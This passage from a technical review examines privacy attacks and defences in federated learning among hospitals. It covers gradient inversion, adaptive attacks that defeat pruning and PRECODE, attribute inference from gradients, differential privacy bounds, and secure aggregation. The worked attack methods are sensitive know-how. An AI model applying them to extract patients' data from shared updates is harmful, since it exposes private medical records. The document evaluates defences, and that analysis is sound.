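Most of Yue and colleagues' tests succeeded without taking the defence into account. An attacker who does take it into account has an easier task, as the fully connected layer again shows. Suppose the client drops every entry smaller than 0.3 in magnitude. The neuron with gradients of 0.5, 0.10 and 0.45 now sends 0.5, 0 and 0.45. If the server treats the zero as a real gradient, it computes a record of (0, 0.9). It can avoid this error by ignoring the zero and using another neuron to find the missing number. If that neuron has a bias gradient of −2, its weight gradients are −0.4 and −1.8, which both survive the pruning and give 0.2 and 0.9 exactly.

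In gradient matching, the equivalent step is to prune the dummy gradient at the same positions as the real one, so that the loss compares only the surviving entries. The attacker can usually identify these entries because they are nonzero. The same step should work against random zeroing, since the attacker doesn't need to predict which entries the client will drop.

Luo and colleagues tested this idea on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They first ran Geiping and colleagues' attack unchanged against five defences at their recommended settings, then adapted it to each one.

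| Defence | Adaptation | PSNR, static attack | PSNR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k pruning (90% removed) | Prune the dummy gradient identically | 12.9 dB | 36.1 dB |
| Soteria (80% of one layer removed) | The same | 10.8 dB | 38.7 dB |
| Dual gradient pruning (smallest 75% and largest 5% removed) | The same | 9.7 dB | 35.6 dB |
| PRECODE | Search for the client's random numbers along with the image | 3.6 dB | 57.4 dB |
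| CENSOR (gradients replaced by ones at right angles to them) | Attack after the defence switches off | 8.2 dB | 16.4 dB |

PRECODE looked like the best of the five defences under the static attack but was the worst under the adaptive one. Its randomness had only added unknowns that the attacker could solve for. On CIFAR-10 colour images, Luo and colleagues list an exact reconstruction for PRECODE but only 23.9 dB for a client with no defence. This may be because the block PRECODE inserts has its own fully connected layers, whose gradients give the attacker more information.

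CENSOR failed for a different reason. It is designed to run only for the first five epochs, because running it throughout training seriously damages accuracy. The attacker therefore waits until those epochs are over. In a cross-silo group, the same hospital returns every round with the same data, so a defence that covers only the early rounds protects very little.

MNIST digits are small and simple, so an increase of more than 20 dB should not be expected for medical scans. Some of the adaptations also assume that the attacker knows the defence's settings, which Luo and colleagues suggest it might learn by deceiving a participant. In a hospital consortium, such deception would often be unnecessary because the members and the server have to agree on the software.

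Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, put the matter in more general terms. An ideal attacker who receives an altered update g̃ should look for the data x that maximise

p(x | g̃) ∝ p(g̃ | x) · p(x)

Here p(x) is how plausible the data are in themselves, and p(g̃ | x) is how likely the client would have been to send g̃ if its data were x. The defence appears only in p(g̃ | x). If the client adds Gaussian noise, for example, maximising this term means minimising the ordinary squared distance between gradients. If the client prunes, the term should ignore the values of the missing entries. In this view, a static attack uses the wrong formula for p(g̃ | x), so its failure is weak evidence of how much g̃ reveals. Luo and colleagues report that the ideal attacker breaks several heuristic defences, but that the theoretical analysis depends on particular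 network architectures. Yue and colleagues cite the same work for a weakness in Soteria, which disturbs only one layer, so an attacker may be able to leave that layer out of the comparison.

Combining defences may help. According to Yue and colleagues, *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang and colleagues, 2021) found that several defences together protect better than one. However, InstaHide, an earlier scheme by some of the researchers behind the 2021 paper, also combined two operations. It blended several training images and randomly flipped signs in the result, but other researchers recovered the originals by writing the blends as a system of noisy linear equations.

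### Traits survive pruning

An attacker needs far less information to infer one fact about the patients than to reconstruct a picture. Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning*, tested how well compression hides such facts. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict income from American census records after removing the column for sex. The attacker tried to infer the sex of a batch of 16 people, all of the same sex, from the batch's gradient.

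The attacker has its own set of similar records, 1,000 by default. It draws batches of men's records and batches of women's records, computes the shared model's gradient on each batch, and trains a classifier to distinguish the two. The static attacker trains on clean gradients. The adaptive attacker first applies the client's defence to every gradient in its training set, so the classifier learns what men's and women's gradients look like after pruning.

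Li and colleagues measured success by the attacker's advantage,

advantage = (p − p*) / (1 − p*)

where p is the share of correct answers and p* is the share that the attacker would get right by always naming the commoner sex. If two-thirds of the people are men, p* is 0.67, and an attacker who is right 90% of the time has an advantage of 0.7. An attacker who learns nothing from the gradients scores 0, and one who is always right scores 1.

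With no defence, the attacker's advantage was 0.9363. Pruning 99% of the gradient reduced the static attacker's advantage to zero, but the adaptive attacker still reached 0.7841. Sign compression also stopped the static attacker but not the adaptive one. Adversarial perturbation changed the gradient just enough to fool a classifier that the client had trained for the purpose. It also reduced the static attacker's advantage to zero, but the adaptive attacker's rose to 1.00, higher than with no defence. The client computed each change from the sex it was trying to hide, so the changes followed a pattern that the adaptive attacker could learn.

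Noise calibrated for differential privacy was the only defence in the comparison that brought the adaptive attacker's advantage near zero. A variational bottleneck, the type of block PRECODE inserts, gave about the same protection against the adaptive and non-adaptive attackers, but that protection was inadequate.

Li and colleagues explain these failures in terms of mutual information, the number of bits that the update reveals about the secret. Shrinking an update does not necessarily remove the information an attacker wants. One of their speech models has a gradient of 67,716 entries. Pruning 99% of them still leaves about 677, which may be enough to reveal a patient's sex, since that is a single bit.

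A defence that did limit the mutual information would restrict every attacker, including ones not yet invented. If the secret a has m possible values, with m greater than two, a result known as Fano's inequality gives

P(error) ≥ (H(a) − I(a; g̃) − 1) / log₂(m − 1)

where H(a) is the attacker's initial uncertainty in bits and I(a; g̃) is the mutual information. Suppose an attacker wants to know which of six ranges contains the share of smokers among a hospital's patients, and at first considers all six equally likely. Then H(a) is 2.58. If the update reveals at most half a bit about the answer, the attacker will be wrong at least 1.08/2.32 = 47% of the time. Pruning and sign compression come with no such limit on I(a; g̃), so the inequality gives them no guarantee.

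When everyone in a batch shares a trait, a larger batch makes the trait easier to infer, because the other differences between people average out. Larger batches also make images harder to reconstruct, so the same setting can protect a clinic's scans while exposing an ethnicity or rare condition that its patients share. An attacker who sees several rounds can combine the evidence from them. If each round alone would shift even odds to 7:3, five independent rounds would give odds of 69:1. Updates from the same patients are not fully independent, so the real gain would be smaller, but on most of Li and colleagues' datasets an attacker who used several rounds did better than any who used only one.

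Learned inverters extend the method to whole records. The attacker generates pairs of records and altered gradients, and trains a network to produce the record from the gradient. This doesn't require differentiating a loss through the client's defence, so a flat function such as the sign doesn't prevent the attack. Luo and colleagues describe one such attack, Learning To Invert, which works against sign compression, pruning and noise, but they object that it assumes access to the distribution of the private data. This assumption may be easier to meet than usual in a consortium of hospitals, because a hospital that owns the server can train the network on its own patient records.

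### Silos with uneven classes

Luo and colleagues also tested whether clients with an uneven mix of classes are easier to attack. They put the ten MNIST digits in random order and kept all the images of the first digit, a fraction ρ of the second, ρ² of the third and so on. At ρ = 0.5, the most common digit makes up about half the data. They attacked 128 batches of ten images for each value of ρ, and the reconstructions improved as the mix became more uneven. They suggest that such a client's data is easier to reconstruct because its gradients are less diverse and mostly reflect its dominant classes.

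This seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' finding that images sharing a label are harder to separate. The choice of images may explain the difference, since two handwritten sevens look so alike that a blend of them resembles both, while a blend of two dogs may resemble neither. Scans of the same organ from the same machine may behave more like the digits, but neither experiment tested that.

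Luo and colleagues designed their own defence, SVDefense, to give uneven clients more protection. It relies on singular value decomposition, which rewrites a layer's gradient matrix as a sum of simple patterns in order of size:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each pattern is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, and σ gives its strength. The client keeps the strongest patterns until their share of the total σ² exceeds a threshold T. If the strengths are 3, 2 and 1, the squares are 9, 4 and 1, and the shares are 64%, 29% and 7%. With T = 0.9 the client sends two patterns, and with T = 0.6 only one. The threshold comes from

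T = 1 − exp(−βe)

where β is a setting and e is the entropy of the shares, which is low when a few patterns dominate. Clients with uneven classes tended to have low entropy, so they get a lower threshold and send less. The method also favours parts of the layer with large gradients, and the server gives clients with low entropy less weight in the average.

On CIFAR-10, SVDefense limited reconstructions to 12.5 dB, compared with 23.9 dB without a defence. Plain Gaussian noise did almost as well at 12.8 dB, although SVDefense had a larger advantage in structural similarity (0.14 against 0.25). Another defence, Outpost, scored better on LPIPS. Luo and colleagues say that SVDefense also outperforms the alternatives against a stronger adaptive attacker and reduces accuracy less.

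They also give a theorem, but it concerns distances between gradients. If an attack can bring its dummy gradient within ε of the true one, the theorem loosens that bound to ε + √(1 − T) · ‖g‖ once the client truncates. With T = 0.9, the added term is about a third of the gradient's length. The theorem raises the upper bound on the attacker's error but sets no lower bound, and a large distance between gradients does not mean that the data are safe. When the update was scaled down to a tenth, its distance from the original was nine-tenths of the original's length, yet the record was still recovered exactly.

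The formulas also imply a case in which SVDefense does nothing. If a client computes its gradient on one record, every row of a fully connected layer's weight gradient is a multiple of that record, so the whole matrix is a single pattern. The entropy and threshold are then zero, and because the client always sends at least one pattern, it sends the whole matrix. The server can read the record off any row up to a scale factor, and can get that factor from the bias gradient if the client sends it unaltered. In an image network with convolutional layers in front, the server would recover only the features those layers produce.

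Giving uneven clients less weight raises a separate problem in a cross-silo group. Luo and colleagues assume that the classes are balanced across all clients combined, so an uneven client is less representative. A cancer centre among general hospitals would have less influence on the shared model because it specialises. It would also have to send the server its entropy, which is a clue to how uneven its patients' diagnoses are.

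### The case that simple compression is enough

Du and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about compression. They describe gradient inversion as constrained, fragile and easy to defend against, and report that even trivial changes to an update could stop the strongest attacks. They tested quantisation, top-k pruning, clipping and noise on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against three attacks, including Yue and colleagues'. Quantisation gave the best balance between protection and accuracy. With two bits per entry, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 resisted the attacks and lost at most 5% in accuracy. Clipping barely affected the attacks, even when it was strict enough to damage accuracy. We would expect this from the scaling example if the clipping shortened the whole update, as is usual.

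The two sets of experiments differ in several ways.

| | Yue and colleagues | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Private images | 16, at 128 × 128 pixels | 10, at 32 × 32 pixels |
| Local training by the victim | Five steps | One step |
| Networks | LeNet in the compression tests, without batch normalisation | ResNet-18 and Swin, a vision transformer |
| Attack adapted to the compression | Only for sign compression | No adaptation described |
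| LPIPS score treated as a leak | No fixed limit; scores of 0.2 to 0.3 treated as revealing | Below 0.1 |

Du and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Yue and colleagues not testing the defences thoroughly in a practical federated setting. Du and colleagues' own system had 100 clients, but the client they attacked held ten images and took a single step on all of them at once, a setup that favours the attacker and that they criticise elsewhere in the same paper. The training settings therefore seem unlikely to explain why the attack did worse in their tests.

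The threshold explains part of the difference. In Du and colleagues' tests, Yue and colleagues' attack scored between 0.12 and 0.18 against quantised updates. Du and colleagues count all these scores as failures because their threshold is 0.1, yet all are lower than the 0.2 that Yue and colleagues report as a success. Scores for images of such different sizes aren't strictly comparable, but a single threshold reduces a continuous scale to success or failure. Even by that standard, the attack succeeded in three of 16 combinations of model, dataset and alteration, two with clipping and one with pruning.

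An average can also hide how exposed the most vulnerable patient is. When Du and colleagues tested unaltered gradients in batches of 100 images, one attack failed by their standard, with an average LPIPS of 0.13, but still recovered the most vulnerable image in 8.75% of trials. They conclude that averages are adequate because such recoveries are unreliable, though a hospital with a duty to each patient might well disagree.

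The network may also matter, because a standard ResNet-18 contains batch normalisation, which hinders an attack that doesn't account for it. The attack's small-image search may also suit large photographs better. If Du and colleagues kept the original reduction factor of four, a CIFAR image would shrink to 8 × 8 pixels during the search, too few to show much detail.

Most importantly, Du and colleagues do not describe adapting the attacks to rounding, pruning or noise. Their tests therefore appear to have been static, and static tests had also made Soteria and PRECODE look safe. Another of their results suggests that discarding most of a gradient can help an attacker. On GoogleNet, an image network built from blocks, they attacked the gradient of one early block, which contains 2.27% of the parameters. The LPIPS score was 0.088, compared with 0.205 for the full gradient. They explain that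 the full gradient is harder to match and that a small, informative part of it can be a better target.

Their evidence about training conditions is stronger. With four CIFAR-10 images and no compression, one attack's score worsened from 0.019 after one local step to 0.25 after eight. When clients trained on several small batches in turn, knowing the batch size hardly helped the attack. After ten batches, it scored 0.143 with that knowledge and 0.145 without it, which seems at odds with the large benefit that Guo and colleagues found from knowing the training settings. Across nine image networks, reconstruction worked only in the early rounds. For VGG-11, the PSNR stayed below 10 dB after about 15 rounds. Stronger attacks are possible, but the trend is consistent. A cross-silo member also takes part in the early rounds, when reconstruction worked.

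The two positions are therefore largely compatible. Existing attacks struggle with updates from long local training on many images, whether or not the client compresses them. Compression itself hinders attackers who ignore it, but is much less of an obstacle to those who account for it. A hospital that already takes 500 local steps has some reason to think its scans are hard to reconstruct, but little reason to count three-bit rounding as a second safeguard. How well Yue and colleagues' attack works on quantised updates remains in dispute. Settling that would require testing the attack on both groups' images, with one measure of success and a loss that models the rounding.

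Du and colleagues' experiments also cover only image reconstruction. They do not address Li and colleagues' adaptive attacker, who could usually tell the sex of the people in a batch from the 1% of the gradient left after pruning.

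## Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any attacker can learn about one record from what a hospital releases. Like the ad hoc defences in the previous section, it relies on random noise, but here a definition governs the amount. Take two datasets D and D′ that differ in one patient's record, and let M be the randomised procedure that turns a dataset into an update, or into a whole series of updates. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

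P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, whatever the server receives would have been almost as likely without the patient's record. Including her record can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8. δ is a small allowance for outcomes whose probability rises by more than this factor. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) advises an ε of about 1, and a δ no larger than one divided by the number of records, for anyone who wants to hide whether a record was used.

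Differential privacy does not limit what an attacker could learn about a patient without her record. For example, it does not prevent a model trained on other people's records from predicting her illness from her age and weight.

### Clipping, noise and accumulated loss

The standard algorithm is DP-SGD, a private version of gradient descent. At each step, the client puts each record into the batch with probability q. It computes a separate gradient gᵢ for every record in the batch, shortens any gradient longer than C to length C, adds up the results and then adds Gaussian noise:

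g̃ = Σ clip(gᵢ) + noise with standard deviation σC on every entry

C caps what one record can contribute, and the noise multiplier σ sets the size of the noise relative to that cap.

The patient with the record (0.2, 0.9) shows why both clipping and noise are necessary. Her bias gradient was 0.5 and her weight gradients were 0.10 and 0.45, for a total length of 0.68. With C = 0.34, clipping halves them to 0.25, 0.05 and 0.225, and dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient still recovers 0.2 and 0.9. If the client then adds noise of 0.31, −0.22 and 0.40, it sends 0.56, −0.17 and 0.625, and the same division gives −0.30 and 1.12. Clipping doesn't hide the record by itself, but it limits the gradient's length, which the client needs in order to set the amount of noise.

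Each further release gives the attacker another noisy look at the same data. Simple addition gives a valid total, so 100 releases at ε = 0.1 cost at most ε = 10. A more careful calculation for Gaussian noise, the moments accountant, shows that the loss grows more slowly:

ε ≈ q · √(T · log(1/δ)) / σ

where T is the number of steps. Take a hospital with 5,000 scans that trains in batches of 50, so q = 0.01. With σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, 10,000 steps cost an ε of roughly 3.4, and four times as many steps would double that. The formula is an approximation, and practitioners use software that computes the total more precisely.

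### Why a better attack does not help

Every attack is a computation on what the client released. Suppose an attacker runs some procedure on the update and concludes "she was in the data" for certain updates. Those updates form a set S, and the definition holds for every set, so it covers this attack whatever procedure the attacker used. Researchers call this the post-processing property. It also means that the server can average, compress or publish a private update without weakening the bound.

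The differential privacy guarantee covers only what passes through the mechanism M. If a hospital adds noise to its gradients but sends its batch-normalisation statistics without noise, the guarantee does not cover those statistics.

The same argument gives a limit on membership inference. The attacker's true positive rate (TPR) is the probability of announcing "she was in the data" when she was, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the probability of announcing it when she was not. The definition then reads

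TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

At ε = 1, an attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 1% has a true positive rate of at most about 2.7% plus δ. At ε = 8, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the right-hand side is 298%, which is no limit at all. (Applying the definition to the attacker's "no" answers gives a limit of 99.97%, which is hardly better.)

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) stresses that these rates refer to repeated runs of the noisy training on the same data. The limit therefore holds for each patient separately, including the one whose record is easiest to detect.

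### Whose data the noise hides

A statement such as "ε = 1" is incomplete without the unit it protects. The datasets D and D′ differ in one training example under record-level DP, but in one hospital's entire dataset under participant-level DP.

Record-level protection weakens when several records share a secret. If a patient has ten scans in the data, replacing them one at a time applies the factor e^ε ten times, so ε = 1 for each scan becomes ε = 10 for the patient. With the same ε per record, the factor for a trait shared by 16 people in a batch would be e¹⁶, or about nine million. A hospital can therefore have a good guarantee for each record but no useful guarantee about a condition that most of its patients have.

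The protection also depends on who adds the noise. *Private Heterogeneous Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server Revisited* (Gao, Lowy et al., 2024) studies inter-silo record-level DP, in which each silo, such as a hospital, makes its own messages private before sending them. This protects the hospital's patients from both the server and the other hospitals. If the hospitals instead send exact updates and the server adds noise to the sum, the privacy bound limits what the other hospitals and users of the finished model can learn, but it doesn't cover the server, which has seen the exact updates.

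Adding the noise at each silo reduces accuracy. If ten hospitals each add noise with standard deviation s, the noise on their average is s/√10, or 0.32s. If a trusted server instead adds noise of size s once to the sum, the noise on the average is 0.10s. *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2025) models an intermediate case where an observer sees only the sum over each region's silos. Each silo's noise then helps protect the other silos in its region, so silos in small regions are more exposed. The paper's model allows a different noise multiplier for each silo.

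Participant-level protection is expensive in a small group even with a trusted server. The server clips each hospital's whole update to length C and adds noise once, so every entry of the average over n hospitals carries noise of

σC / n

With ten hospitals this is σC/10, and with 1,000 participants it is σC/1,000, so for the same clipping and noise multiplier, the ten hospitals' average has 100 times as much noise. In a model with 11 million weights and σ = 1, the noise on their average has a length of about 332C, while the average update can be no longer than C. With 1,000 participants, the noise has a length of about 3.3C. Noise partly cancels over many rounds because it points in a new direction each time, but the ten hospitals' noise is still 100 times as large.

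Random sampling widens the gap between large and small federations. If a round would have ε = 1 with everyone taking part, and the server instead picks 1% of the participants at random and keeps its choice secret, ε falls to ln(1 + 0.01 · (e − 1)), or about 0.017. Ten hospitals that join every round get no such reduction. *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025) rejects participant-level DP for this reason, reporting that with five clients per round, ε would be unusably large whatever the noise. In fact, enough noise can always lower ε, but it would probably make the model useless.

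Many consortia may not need this level of protection to hide who took part, since the members have signed a contract with one another. They would need it to hide facts about a hospital as a whole, such as how many of its patients have a particular disease.

### When a large ε still stops reconstruction

An attacker who wants to know whether a patient was in the data needs one bit. Reconstructing her scan takes far more, and a weak guarantee may be enough to prevent it. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, made this precise for an attacker who already knows every training record except one. Let κ be the best chance of a successful guess from prior knowledge alone, before seeing any output. If the training satisfies DP with δ = 0, then after seeing the output

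P(success) ≤ κ · e^ε

If training had used another record in place of the target, the output would contain no information about the target, and the attacker would succeed with probability at most κ. Putting the target back can multiply the probability of any outcome, including success, by at most e^ε, so the attacker then succeeds with probability at most e^ε κ.

Suppose a scan shows a four-digit number and the attacker considers all 10,000 possibilities equally likely, so κ is 0.0001. The attacker's chance of finding the number is at most 0.55% at ε = 4 and at most 30% at ε = 8. Above ε = 9.2, the guarantee sets no limit on that chance.

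For a whole image, the limit holds up to a much larger ε. Suppose the attacker knows only that the image, written as 3,072 numbers, lies in a ball of radius one, and counts any guess within distance one half as a success. Then κ is at most 0.5³⁰⁷², and the limit disappears only when ε exceeds about 2,100. Balle and colleagues prove that when the attacker knows this little, any ε that grows more slowly than the number of dimensions makes success extremely unlikely. But few real attackers know so little. Anyone who has seen chest X-rays knows roughly what the next one will look like, and a neighbouring hospital may hold most of a patient's record and want only the missing diagnosis. If there are ten equally likely diagnoses, κ is 0.1 and the limit disappears at ε = 2.3.

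In the extreme case, where the attacker has narrowed the target down to two candidates, reconstruction becomes membership inference. Balle and colleagues also prove a converse, that a mechanism that protects strongly enough against exact reconstruction for every such pair must be differentially private. A guarantee that covers reconstruction but not membership must therefore assume limits on what the attacker knows.

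Their own attack trained a network to turn a finished model's weights into the missing image. On MNIST digits, DP stopped it even at large values of ε, with negligible loss of accuracy. A federated server has more information, because it receives updates throughout training. Hayes and colleagues gave an attacker the noisy gradient from every step, and at large ε this attack did far better than the one on the finished model. It still began to work only at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on MNIST, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on CIFAR-10.

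That attacker knew almost nothing about the missing image. Hayes and colleagues then gave another attacker a shortlist of ten candidates, one of them correct. For each candidate, the attacker computes the clipped gradient that the candidate would have produced, multiplies it entry by entry with the noisy gradient and adds up the products. The total tends to be largest for the right candidate, because the matching entries add up as the noise averages out. Blind guessing would be right 10% of the time. At ε = 4 on MNIST, the attack was right about 15% of the time when each step sampled 1% of the data, and about 32% of the time when it sampled 99%.

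Hayes and colleagues also derived a tighter bound directly from the noise, the sampling rate and the number of steps. It gave limits of about 20% and 35% for these two cases, so no attack could have done much better. The simple formula κ · e^ε would have given no limit. The two cases had the same ε and δ but quite different risks, so a hospital mainly worried about reconstruction should ask for the training settings as well as ε.

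*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) turns this kind of analysis into a procedure for a particular deployment. A developer enters the sampling rates and noise multipliers of every run counted against the training data, together with a sample of similar records, and obtains a lower bound on the reconstruction error. The developer can also start from a desired error and solve for the noise. If no records can be spared for the sample, the developer can instead declare a limit on their variance, which gives a looser bound.

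Allowing a larger ε can greatly reduce the loss of accuracy. Hayes and colleagues took an image network pretrained on public ImageNet photographs and retrained its last layer on CIFAR-10, with all the data in one place. Accuracy was 61.9% at ε = 1, 89.1% at ε = 10 and 91.3% at ε = 100, compared with 93.9% without DP.

### The FedCDP test

These theorems seem to conflict with an experiment by Yue and colleagues, who recovered recognisable images despite FedCDP, a defence based on DP. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021) proposed FedCDP in *Gradient-Leakage Resilient Federated Learning*. At every local step, the client clips each example's gradient layer by layer, by default to C = 4, and adds Gaussian noise with σ = 6. Wei and colleagues calculated ε = 0.82 at δ = 10⁻⁵ for 100 rounds of 100 local steps on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Their gradient-matching attack, which used ordinary distance, recovered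 unprotected images within 25 iterations but failed against FedCDP after 300.

Yue and colleagues applied the attack that had worked on compressed updates, with its small-image search and sharpening network, to clipped gradients with added noise. They measured the noise by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the clipped gradient divided by the power of the noise, in decibels. Most of the structure of the images remained visible at 0 dB, where the two are equal. The images gradually degraded as the noise increased, but some structure survived even at −20 dB, where the noise has 100 times the power of the signal. Yue and colleagues concluded that DP-SGD and its federated version may need careful redesign.

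Whether this counts against DP depends on ε. Yue and colleagues list ε values of 108.0, 15.2, 4.6, 1.9 and 1.0 for SNRs of −20, −15, −10, −5 and 0 dB. This order cannot be right, because a lower SNR means more noise, and more noise gives a smaller ε. Their discussion of the results also treats a lower SNR as a stronger defence. If the list is reversed, ε = 1.0 corresponds to −20 dB, and the images that kept most of their structure come from ε = 108, where DP guarantees practically nothing about membership.

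Even the reversed figures are hard to accept for a single attacked record. A gradient clipped to length C has an average power of at most C²/d in a layer with d weights, and the noise has power σ²C², so

SNR ≤ 1 / (d · σ²)

For a layer of 10,000 weights and Wei and colleagues' σ of 6, the SNR is about −56 dB. An SNR of −20 dB in the same layer requires σ to be 0.1 or less, which is far too little noise for an ε near 1. If Yue and colleagues used SNR in its usual sense, all their tests had much less noise than FedCDP's default setting, so it is unsurprising that structure survived.

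One weakness of the ε of 0.82 is that it relies on a sampling rate of 1%, which Wei and colleagues calculate over the pooled data of all clients. They argue that this is justified because each class is selected as often as its overall share would suggest, but sampling lowers ε only if the attacker cannot tell which records the client used. A server that receives each update separately can identify which hospital sent it, so the relevant rate is the hospital's own. If a hospital has 200 scans and trains in batches of 50, it uses 25% of its scans at each step, and the approximate formula gives an ε about 25 times as large as at 1%. By Yue and colleagues' description, the client they attacked used all 16 of its images in every step, so sampling would not lower its ε.

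A reconstruction could also show some visible structure even if the privacy guarantee is sound. Yue and colleagues' attacker had the labels and a network trained on ImageNet photographs, so it could fill in plausible features that the update never revealed. They argue that DP may not protect attributes such as the pixels of an image. This is correct for attributes that an attacker can infer from other people's data, but Balle and colleagues' theorem does limit how well an attacker can reconstruct the details of one person's image, provided that ε is small enough and refers to that person's record.

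### Five heuristic defences and a tuned baseline

If strong guarantees reduce accuracy so much, a heuristic defence might still be the better choice in practice. Aerni and colleagues tested that idea on five heuristic defences for models trained on CIFAR-10. They trained the models centrally, and the attacker examined the trained model, so the results are more relevant to how defences should be compared than to how well they protect federated updates.

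The comparison required models with similar accuracy. None of the five original evaluations used a DP-SGD baseline with more than 80% accuracy, which made the heuristic defences look like the only practical choice. Aerni and colleagues applied recent improvements to DP-SGD and added much less noise, tuning it until it reached at least 88% accuracy, as all five defences did.

Aerni and colleagues attacked each model with membership inference, adapting the attack to each defence. The attacker trains many models, some with a given record and some without, and checks which group the attacked model's response to that record resembles. They also targeted deliberately vulnerable records, because an average over all records can hide a complete failure to protect some of them. They give the extreme example of a "defence" that publishes whether one particular person was in the data and reveals nothing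 about anyone else. In a test on 50,000 records, the attack's true positive rate would exceed its false positive rate by at most 0.002 percentage points, so the defence would pass.

The new tests found about ten times as much leakage as the original evaluations. The tuned DP-SGD baseline protected the vulnerable records better than any of the five heuristic defences, at similar accuracy. However, its ε was so large that its formal guarantee was vacuous. The evidence for its protection is therefore that it withstood an adaptive attack, which a heuristic defence could also have done.

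DP-SGD was also the most effective defence in the gradient tests by Li and colleagues, but stopping inference completely often required so much noise that the model was no longer useful.

### Accuracy across unlike silos

In principle, private training need not lose more accuracy when hospitals' data differ. Gao and colleagues give algorithms for inter-silo record-level DP whose excess risk, the gap between the trained model's expected error and the lowest achievable, is of the best possible order even when the silos' data differ. Earlier work had shown this only for silos with similar data. The result requires a convex loss, which has no local minima worse than the global one, so it covers logistic regression on patient tables but not deep image networks.

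Experiments suggest that adding noise reduces accuracy much less when more clients take part. In Wei and colleagues' MNIST tests, each client held only two of the ten digits. With five of 100 clients training in each round, FedCDP reached 81.5% accuracy, compared with 92.4% without noise. With 500 of 10,000 clients, it reached 96.6%, compared with 97.9%. The loss in accuracy thus fell from 10.9 percentage points to 1.3.

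The individual accuracies may be unreliable. Wei and colleagues also tested participant-level noise with σ = 6 and C = 4, which imply a standard deviation of 24 on every entry of a client's update. Averaging over five clients reduces this to about 11. Trained weights are usually well below 1, so the reported accuracy of 80.3% is hard to explain unless the experiment used less noise than the published algorithm prescribes. In that case, the true ε would be higher.

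Results on clinical data are less favourable. *A Comparative Benchmark* added record-level DP-SGD to FedProx, a version of federated averaging that discourages local models from drifting away from the shared one. The task was to predict which patients would die, in a setting where the clients differed from one another and few patients died.

| Measure | Without DP | With DP |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.255 | 0.215 |
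| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 0.295 | 0.230 |
| Recall (share of deaths predicted) | 0.443 | 0.674 |
| Precision (share of alarms that were right) | 0.221 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy | 0.958 | 0.910 |

For every 100 deaths, the model without DP predicted 44 and raised about 156 false alarms. With DP, it predicted 67 but raised about 418 false alarms. Part of this change comes from a different alarm threshold, which a hospital could adjust. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds, fell by 16%, so the model also became worse at distinguishing patients who died from those who survived. Accuracy fell from 96% to 91%, but from that figure alone a reader could have learned little about the effect on a ward.

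*Federated Learning Architecture* (2026) reports that splitting datasets among more clients (three, five, then ten) lowered accuracy and raised ε. With three clients, one model reached 81.85% accuracy at an ε of 0.34. Smaller local datasets could explain the rise in ε even if every client had the same mix of data, because a fixed-size batch is a larger share of a smaller dataset.

The most encouraging clinical results have a weak privacy guarantee. *Recovering Clinical Utility Under Differential Privacy* (2026) tested FedCVR, an adaptive aggregation method, on cardiovascular data from several institutions, holding out each institution in turn. Under DP, the model had an F1 of 0.792 and an area under the ROC curve of 0.96, where 1 means perfect separation of sick and healthy patients. Tertulino and Alencar had earlier tested the same method on synthetic data and found an F1 of 0.84 without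 DP and 0.78 at an ε of about 13.4. The two F1 scores under DP are close, but they come from different data and kinds of test, so the 0.06 drop on synthetic data may not hold for real hospitals.

At ε = 13.4, the factor e^ε is about 660,000. The simple reconstruction bound, which ignores δ, therefore places no limit on an attacker who has narrowed a record to fewer than 660,000 equally likely versions. A chest X-ray has vastly more possible versions than that, but a cardiovascular record with a dozen fields has far fewer if the attacker already knows the patient's age, sex and blood pressure.

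## Secure aggregation and servers that alter the model

One reason for hospitals to add their own noise is that the server sees every update separately. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, which is all that federated averaging needs. (For a weighted average, each hospital first multiplies its update by its number of examples.) Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues at Google designed the standard version for phones in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), and added proofs and timings in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017).

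### Masks that cancel

Suppose hospitals A, B and C hold updates of 5, 7 and 9. Each pair agrees on a random number that the server does not know: 3 for A and B, 10 for A and C, and 4 for B and C. One member of each pair adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it.

| Hospital | Update | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +3, +10 | 18 |
| B | 7 | −3, +4 | 8 |
| C | 9 | −10, −4 | −5 |
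| Total | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The server adds 18, 8 and −5 and gets 21, because every mask is added once and subtracted once. In a real update, each of the millions of entries gets its own masks. The hospitals also round the entries to whole numbers and let the arithmetic wrap round at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock. Every masked value is then equally likely, whatever the update, so the server can learn nothing about A from A's message that it couldn't learn from the total.

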